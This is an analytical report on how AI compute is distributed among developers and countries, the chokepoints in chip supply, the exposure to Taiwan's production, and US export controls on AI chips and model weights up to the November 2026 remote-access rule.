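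| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent company |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's operating total was then about 16 million, lower than the 20 million sold because new chips take months to install. So the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

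Google owned about 5 million H100e, but about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI therefore can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, although Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI rented. Meta likewise uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

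A developer uses only part of its share of computing power for a single training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of models. Training Astra took chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Compute can also change hands without any chip moving. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. The deal increased the compute Anthropic was using by about a quarter but left the American total unchanged.

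Epoch AI's data on users do not yet cover any Chinese developers. If the Institute for Progress's ratio of ten held for the developers in the table, the leading five in China would have averaged about 120,000 H100e. A developer of that size could finish a run as large as Grok 4's in four months, or an Astra-sized run in eight, if it stopped everything else. The calculation is rough because the ratio comes from a later date than the table and an average does not show the large difference between ByteDance and the smaller companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

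The Chinese state could pool the country's chips under one developer, a possibility Parrack considers as an objection to relying on the American lead. That developer would have two million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would be a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips in many data centres with different owners, so no single run could use them all efficiently, but an Astra-sized run needs only a seventh of them. The national ratio is therefore a better guide to what China could do if its government made one model a priority than the developer ratio, which describes what Chinese companies can do separately.

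### The rest of the world

If the United States has 72 percent of the compute and China 10, all other countries share about 18 percent, or some 3.6 million H100e. Much of that belongs to American cloud companies. In the ownership data, owners outside China and the five big American companies hold at most 24 percent, and they include other American companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX.

For each of nine countries, the table lists one large cluster and a large model by a local developer. The fourth column shows how many operations the cluster could perform in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Some countries may have larger, undisclosed private clusters.

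| Country | Cluster | Who controls it | FLOP in 100 days | A large local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's first phase, 18,000 GB300s (planned) | Humain, a state company | 1.6×10²⁶ | Aramco's model, about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| France | Bruyères-le-Châtel, 13,800 GB300s (ordered) | Mistral | 1.2×10²⁶ | Mistral Large 4, a trillion parameters |
| Germany | JUPITER, about 24,000 GH200s | Jülich research centre, with the EU's supercomputing body | 8×10²⁵ | Teuken-7B, about 2×10²³ FLOP |
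| Switzerland | Alps, 10,752 GH200s | ETH Zurich's supercomputing centre | 4×10²⁵ | Apertus 70B, 6×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Japan | SoftBank, 4,000 B200-class chips | SoftBank | 3×10²⁵ | LLM-jp-3 172B, 2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| South Korea | Naver Cloud, 4,000 B200-class chips | Naver | 3×10²⁵ | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, 5,448 GH200s | University of Bristol | 2×10²⁵ | Gemini, partly developed in London, on Google's chips |
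| India | E2E Networks, 1,024 B200-class chips | E2E Networks | 8×10²⁴ | Sarvam-105B, under 10²⁴ FLOP |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt (planned) | G42, with American companies | Depends on the chips | Falcon 180B, 4×10²⁴ FLOP |

The chip counts for Japan, South Korea and India come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which also lists a Deutsche Telekom cluster in Munich with 10,000 chips of the same class. The Munich cluster is about as powerful as JUPITER, so Germany has two clusters that could each come close to 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. No German developer has trained a model with anywhere near that much compute.

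France has the strongest developer outside the United States and China, Mistral. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters in total. If Large 4 has the same proportion of active parameters as Large 3 and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives about 7×10²⁴ FLOP for its training. Three thousand H200s could do that in 70 days.

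A trillion-parameter release therefore does not prove that a country has many chips, since Mistral could have trained such a model on a modest rented cluster. In March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 GB300 chips of its own. At full size, that site could perform the same 7×10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, or 10²⁶ in under three months.

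Switzerland has trained a model on a public supercomputer. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre used the Alps machine to train Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took nearly twice as much compute as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, yet Apertus is much weaker, so that much compute is clearly not enough on its own to produce a frontier model. Its makers used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners asked not to be included, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek also had better training methods and more experience.

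Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it uses the computing power of its American parent, and the chips may be in other countries. At the end of 2025, DeepMind's share of that computing power was nearly 300 times the size of Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The British government could regulate DeepMind as a company on its territory, but it could not replace Google's chips if Google moved the work elsewhere.

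The Gulf states may soon have more chips than any European country, but less control over them. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would reach 5 gigawatts, and Epoch AI very roughly estimated its eventual capacity at 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is to build the campus, and American companies are to help operate it. An Emirati government research institute trained Falcon 180B, the country's best-known model, on 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud.

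Announced plans are weak evidence of what a country can do. Of the roughly 2 million Grace Blackwell chips that Air Street Press tracks in publicly disclosed projects worldwide, just under 5 percent were in service and about 80 percent had only been announced. The same caution applies to the large sites that Epoch AI listed as planned in 2025, including 3 gigawatts in South Korea, a gigawatt in India, and a campus in France for which developers promised 500,000 chips by 2028.

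### How many jurisdictions can do a frontier run alone

A country counts as independently capable only if it has enough chips on its territory, someone there controls them, and it can carry on without another state's consent.

Only the United States and China have enough computing power for a training run at the scale of Astra. Several American companies could each do one on chips they own or rent in the United States. China could do one by combining the chips of several companies, or perhaps by using ByteDance's alone.

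France will have enough computing power for a tenth of that scale, 10²⁶ FLOP, once Mistral's site is complete. Germany could reach 10²⁶ FLOP by using JUPITER for a single model for four months, but the scientists who use it would lose access during that time. The two countries could also combine Mistral's chips, JUPITER and the Munich cluster, which total about 81,000 H100e. That is enough for 2.8×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if the links between them didn't slow the run. For a rule about releasing weights, France and Germany may count as one jurisdiction, since the EU's AI Act applies in both.

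Saudi Arabia would pass 10²⁶ with Humain's first 18,000 chips. But both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates need American permission to import such chips, so they fail the condition on consent. In September 2026, the Emirati company G42 was considering American ownership as a way to protect its chip supply, according to a news item listed alongside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

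Malaysia and Indonesia have large data centres whose chips belong to foreign companies or serve foreign customers. Either government could seize the machines, since they are on its territory. It would then need a developer able to use them, and it would probably get no more chips or spare parts. It might manage one training run, but it could not stay near the frontier.

In Europe, Mistral needs nobody's approval to run the machines it already has. But it will have to keep buying chips to stay at a tenth of the frontier's computing power as the frontier grows, and Nvidia can sell them only on terms that the US government allows. China is in a stronger position than Europe because it makes some of its own chips, though far fewer than it would like.

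Two countries therefore have enough computing power for a run as large as Astra, and three or four have enough for a run a tenth as large, depending on whether France and Germany count separately. If a country must also be able to replace and add to its chips without American consent, only two qualify at either size. The list would be longer if it included countries whose developers rent computing power abroad, because any company with enough money can train a large model that way until its supplier, or the supplier's government, refuses to provide the computing power.

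Premise 2 is true on all of these counts, but China is second on the list, and its developers already publish weights close to the frontier.

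## Why so few firms and countries can make the chips

Premise 3 holds that those who control the supply of AI chips can keep others from getting them. This is plausible because no country makes a leading AI chip alone, and several stages of production have only one to three competitive suppliers.

### From design to server

| Stage | Leading firms | Where they are based | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
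| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | The only seller |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Taiwan has 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips, by a 2025 account |
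| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly the whole supply; SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Packages the leading chips of all four big American designers |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Most AI servers, but with many competitors |

Designers decide what the chip's billions of transistors do and send the plans to a factory. The figure for Nvidia, from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), leaves out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, which are no longer marginal. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newcomers struggle because most AI software is written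 for Nvidia hardware, but Google, which began using its first AI chip in 2015, solved that problem by writing its own software.

Lithography machines use light to project a chip's design onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths allow finer features. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in older deep-ultraviolet machines, by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Sastry and colleagues note that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML also relies on specialist suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss for its mirrors, so a rival would have to reproduce their work too.

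In fabrication the hard part is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model gives

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At 0.1 defects, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent, and the H100's processor, at 8.1 square centimetres, has a yield of 44 percent. At 0.3 defects the phone chip still manages 74 percent but the H100 falls to 9. Makers rescue some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a factory that does well with phones may still be hopeless at AI chips. Defects fall with practice, and practice requires customers, who prefer the factory with the fewest defects. Even TSMC needed more than four years from announcing its Arizona plant in 2020 to producing chips there in volume.

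Taiwan's dominance is specific to advanced logic chips, which do calculations. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts Taiwan's share at 18 percent of the world's semiconductor production but 92 percent of capacity for the most complex logic chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 percent chance of working, 78 percent of stacks work; at 95 percent, only 54 percent do. Even Samsung, which had led the memory business for decades, took about eighteen months to get its 12-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests.

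TSMC then joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Finally, assemblers put the chips into servers, a stage that is much easier to expand. In late 2025 the assembler Quanta planned to at least double its production capacity by the end of 2026, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Moving Strongly into an Uncertain 2026* (2025).

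The stage of production that most limits chip supply changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity around the start of 2025 and were buying almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the second half of that year. Memory had become the constraint after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory's share of the cost of a chip's components rose from about half to two-thirds in two years. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

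The same four companies used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers, since phones and computers need them too. An AI chip designer short of wafers can outbid a phone maker for them, but it can't get much more HBM this way because other buyers use little of it.

### Testing for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they or their governments can cut off buyers. How much this hurts a buyer depends on how good the best available alternative is and how long it takes someone to build a better one.

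EUV lithography, which ASML supplies, comes closest to having a single supplier and no substitute. TSMC's current 3-nanometre chips depend on it, and the only known alternative source is a Chinese prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025 (Tricontinental, 2026). But a factory can make fairly advanced chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times with deep-ultraviolet machines, which both ASML and Japan's Nikon make. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 this way, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s. An H100 does roughly three times as much arithmetic, so a run that needs 100,000 H100s would need about 320,000 A100s and considerably more electricity. Deep-ultraviolet machines are therefore an inferior substitute for a country willing to use the chips of 2020, but a country that wants to match current chips has no substitute for ASML's EUV machines.

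TSMC is the leading maker of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel, which also have advanced factories, are weaker substitutes. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* says there is no viable alternative to TSMC at the performance AI designers require, which fairly describes what Nvidia would choose. But a customer that Taiwan refused would accept a poor yield from Samsung or Intel rather than go without chips. Taiwan could therefore cut off a customer completely only if South Korea and the United States also refused to supply it.

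Three companies, all in allied countries, supply the memory, so a cutoff works only if all three refuse to sell. They did so when new American controls closed the Chinese market, but Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the controls took effect. The episode is evidence that governments can get competing firms to all stop selling to a country, and that buyers will stockpile when they expect a cutoff. Complying was easier because American demand soon absorbed everything the three could make. The controls will cost them more in lost sales if the shortage ends.

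Hirshleifer's distinction between weakest-link and best-shot goods applies here too. Within a stage of production, refusal to sell is a weakest-link good, because a single willing seller defeats it. Across stages it is a best-shot good, because a chip that lacks any one component is useless, so a government can block production without controlling the whole chain. But a country can either buy finished chips or make its own, and a government has to block both routes. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a country EUV machines, that country can still buy chips from Nvidia, and if only Nvidia refuses, it can still build a factory.

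### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable, concentrated

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for governing AI through compute. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none.

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. It also notes that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run there. A rule about weights faces the further difficulty that some models can be trained at sites too small to stand out in satellite images. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips for V3 would have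 drawn only about 3 megawatts at the ratio of power to chips in the big American sites.

Premise 3 depends on computing power being excludable. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at once, and whoever has the chip can disconnect anyone else. But anybody can copy published data or algorithms very easily, and the American government failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Published weights are just as easy to copy, which is why it is attractive to control the chips before any weights are published.

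Once a chip is sold, the buyer controls who can use it, and the exporting government cannot switch it off. A chokepoint in chip supply therefore lets a government slow the growth of another country's stock by blocking new deliveries, but does little about the chips that country already has.

Compute is far easier to quantify than talent, because anyone with access to the chips can count them and look up their rated speed. Counting is much harder without that access, which is why estimates of China's share differ so widely. Chip counts also become a less reliable measure of capability each year, as better methods achieve more with the same number of operations.

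Concentration supports the other three properties, because a few suppliers can count what they ship and choose their customers. Sastry and colleagues warned that this concentration could change. Since then, Google's chips have weakened Nvidia's position in design, while fabrication, lithography and memory remain about as concentrated as before.

### From private monopoly to state power

ASML and TSMC gave governments leverage over other countries without intending to, through a process that *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes. Businesses looking for efficiency converge on a few hubs, and each new customer makes the hub more useful or more skilled, until leaving it is expensive. A state with authority over the hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

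Their main example is SWIFT, the service that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to replace telex and to avoid depending on the system of a competitor, the bank later called Citibank. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions used SWIFT, and a bank without it could hardly do business abroad. Although SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, the European Union had no agency comparable to the US Treasury's sanctions office. It used SWIFT against other countries only when the United States urged it to and all its members agreed.

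Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. States that share hubs may have to act together. The chip industry looks similar. ASML is Dutch, but the United States has a more developed export-control system and claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. These goods include ASML's machines, in part because their light sources come from San Diego.

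A firm's nationality is a poor guide to who controls it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it produces, and argue that neither alone establishes government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Micron is American but makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so three governments have some leverage over it.

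Farrell and Newman also describe limits to this power, which apply to chips too. Oil and server assembly are hard to weaponise in this way because they have many sellers. Targets respond by building their own alternatives. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from suppliers in 2018, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Allies may defect if they think the leading state is abusing its position, which matters most when the allies own the hubs.

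Cutting off chips is a weaker weapon than cutting off payments because it takes effect more slowly. A developer that loses access to new chips can keep training on its old ones for years, whereas a bank that loses access to SWIFT is affected the same day.

### Who can deny chips and who can train

The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each have authority over a stage of chipmaking that others can't easily replace. Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive coatings for wafers and some of the equipment that EUV production requires. Of these five countries, only the United States also has the computing power for a training run at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

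China can train frontier models but has no comparable hold on advanced chips, though it can retaliate through other parts of the supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies over 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. China also controls about half of the world's printed circuit board production, according to *Chained to China* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025). *No Gas, No Chips* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic and recommends alternative suppliers and mineral reserves instead.

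Keeping the number of capable countries small therefore depends on governments that have no frontier weights of their own. Their firms lose sales and they risk Chinese retaliation, while the lead they protect is mostly American. They may still cooperate because they are concerned about the technology or rely on the United States for defence.

Taiwan does not train frontier models, partly by choice. Cumulative world sales reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and are growing 2.5-fold a year, which implies about another 30 million in 2026. Almost all of those chips pass through Taiwanese factories. At that rate, Taiwan ships enough for an Astra-sized run about every three days. The chips belong to Nvidia, Google and others. A single seizure would give Taiwan more compute than any European country has, though it would need a developer, electricity and Korean memory to go on.

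### If Taiwan's output stopped

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off most of the world's supply of these chips at once. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a supply shock in Taiwan and a decoupling.

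Such tables capture indirect dependence on chips. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of each dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronics, and the electronics maker spends 20 cents of each dollar on chips. The electronics then add another 2 cents' worth of chips, so the carmaker's total exposure is 4 cents. Repeating this calculation for every layer of suppliers gives a figure for the whole economy. China's figure is higher, as expected for a country that assembles much of the world's electronics. However, cost can understate a chip's importance, because a car that lacks a one-dollar chip may not leave the factory.

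The ratio of 2.7 describes the economy and could be misleading if applied to AI. The United States probably has more to lose than China in frontier training, because nearly all its new AI chips come through Taiwan, while China makes some of its own.

Estimates of the total damage are very large, but they measure different things:

- A confidential study for the American chip industry in 2022 found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*.
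- Bloomberg Economics (2026) put the cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. That covers the whole conflict, with chips as one part.
- ITIF cites research from the US International Trade Commission in which a major disruption raises American prices for logic chips by 59 percent.

Taiwan's chip factories have given China a reason to leave the island alone, an idea known as the silicon shield. Lawfare points out that cutting China off from the factories' most advanced chips could weaken that reason, so the restrictions may make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. It is uncertain how strong the shield ever was, since a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons might accept losing the chips.

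Chips already in data centres would keep working after a stoppage, so the United States would start with its present lead over China. But the largest training run could no longer grow nearly as fast as it has recently. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plant in Arizona would supply some chips to America and its allies. Any country with its own chip factories, even inefficient ones, could begin to catch up.

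## US rules on who may train where, and how much gets past them

Several governments could stop a country from getting AI chips, but the United States sets most of the rules on who gets them. It has rewritten those rules repeatedly since 2022. Premise 3, that those who control the supply of AI chips can keep others from getting them, depends on what the rules cover and how many chips get past them.

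### From shipping chips to controlling their use

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, began requiring a licence to send China AI chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on it. The bureau closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also began requiring a licence to send restricted chips to a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

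The rules measure a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit from October 2023 was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The United States relented that July, but by then China had its own doubts about the chip and restricted imports of it.

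None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer barred from importing H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia, unless the developer or its purpose was under separate sanctions.

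### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied worldwide, covered weights as well as chips, and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Japan, France, Germany, United Kingdom | Almost unlimited |
| Most other countries | Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
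| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Licence required, with refusal the normal answer |

The exceptions mattered most to the middle group. A customer there could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but sellers still had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security in advance about shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also describes special authorisations for trusted data-centre operators. A company from the middle group with one of these authorisations could eventually buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. According to the bureau, it had to meet security requirements that covered its owners, suppliers and staff. American cloud companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and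 could put no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group.

These quotas would have limited where the largest models could be trained. At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days but need about 19 months for a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's. A company with 320,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in three months. So a country such as India could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP within its quota if it put nearly all its chips into one run. To keep up with the frontier, it would have needed the US government to approve one of its companies.

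The rule also created an export classification, 4E091, for model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP whose developers had not published the weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called advanced closed-weight models. Sending these weights abroad required a licence, with broad exceptions for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies.

The classification also applied to models trained outside the United States. American law already claimed authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended that authority to weights. If a developer abroad used chips subject to American controls to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights became subject to American export law, and the developer might need the US government's permission to send them to a third country. Almost every chip suitable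 for such a run contains American technology, so on paper this authority covered nearly all future frontier models.

But the rule exempted published weights. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could post them online for anyone without one. Foreign developers could also avoid the rule by publishing their weights. American export law generally does not apply to published information, and the bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at a time when the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open one, since controlling it would have achieved little.

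4E091 was therefore a rule against theft and private transfer. It would not have stopped anyone from releasing open weights, and it would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. This built the weakest-link problem into the regulation, because a strong open release in China could have removed the reason for controlling a comparable closed model in California.

Chip companies disliked the rule's quotas, and several governments objected to their place in its ranking. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that for the next eighteen months companies did not know which parts of the rule still applied.

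### H200 sales to China

The Trump administration then began to allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to China. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, which makes it six to seven times as fast as the H20. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could have it, and in January 2026 the bureau began to judge each application separately instead of refusing them by default. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

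The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, sets out the conditions on the sales. The exporter had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that the sale would not take factory capacity from chips meant for them. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to avoid renting the chips to anyone the United States would have refused. The chips also had to travel through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

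The cap sets a ratio for H200s only. American developers were by then buying mostly Blackwells, so the cap preserved a two-to-one American advantage in an older product without setting a ratio for total computing power.

By July 2026 the United States had licensed more Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible and officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first H200s had reached China by late August. Sales then jumped, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping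 them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not rule out a return, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. A single developer with all of them in one place could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in five or six months. One quarter's legal sales therefore gave China enough chips for a run that had been the world's largest a year earlier, although several customers presumably shared them.

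### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which means it applies before the public comment period ends, in this case on 19 January 2027.

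The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the supply of chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. A volume above 12 million TPP is significant, and the bureau decides on applications case by case.

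The requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre that bought its chips for European customers later rents them to a Chinese developer, the owner needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original purchase. The requirement also covers American chips built into a foreign company's servers, however small their share of the servers' value.

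Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The main threat to an operator is therefore being unable to get more chips. That would ruin a cloud company that wants to keep growing, but would matter much less to one that has all the machines it needs.

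Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual user is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the supplier files regular reports. The bureau can add more countries, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

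Tencent's lease of 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia from the British company Nscale falls under both requirements. Nscale is not American, so sending it chips in Indonesia now needs a licence. Tencent is Chinese, and the chips equal about 15,000 H100s, some twenty times the limit, so serving Tencent needs a licence too. Most such cases depended on the location of the chips before November 2026, but where the developer is headquartered now matters at least as much.

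The rule has gaps, some of them deliberate. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance can keep renting chips abroad to recommend videos to TikTok users, but somebody has to check that it does not also use them to train language models. Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, since its licences are for exports and its text concerns overseas data centres. A developer that moved its headquarters and its parent company out of China would fall outside the basic definition too, although data centres must check their customers for Chinese ownership and control.

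### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s perform

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The table gives the time that much computing power would need for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
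| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 3.3×10²⁴ | 4 months |
| The EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| The threshold of the former US weight control | 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | almost 10²⁷ | About 100 years |

So a Chinese developer cannot produce a frontier model on the chips it can rent from one data centre without a licence. But it could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best published model when it came out at the end of 2024. Unless the bureau lowers the limit, better methods will let developers produce stronger models each year with the same 760 chips.

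A developer might also rent just under the limit in many places. The 29,000 H100s that can finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would fill the limit at 38 data centres, and an Astra-sized run would fill it at about 380. To guard against this, the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. Two halls owned by one cloud company and joined by its own fibre clearly qualify. It is less clear whether 38 unrelated suppliers would qualify if their only connection was a customer that trained a separate copy of its model in each and averaged the results every few hours, as in DiLoCo. The licence requirement depends on knowledge, and none of the suppliers would need to know about the others.

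Such a run would be slow, awkward and hard to keep secret, so the limit is a serious obstacle to large runs as long as data centres obey it.

### Control over training without control over weights

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, so the United States now has no general export control on model weights. But it has extended its control over training from chip sales to the rental of fairly small clusters in any foreign country.

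The two decisions are consistent with preserving an American lead but poorly suited to keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone. The dangers the bureau lists, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, all come from models that hostile states might train or run themselves. An American company can publish the weights of a model trained on 100,000 Blackwells, and a Chinese laboratory that is barred from renting 1,000 H100s in Singapore can download them the same day. It would then need only enough chips to run the model.

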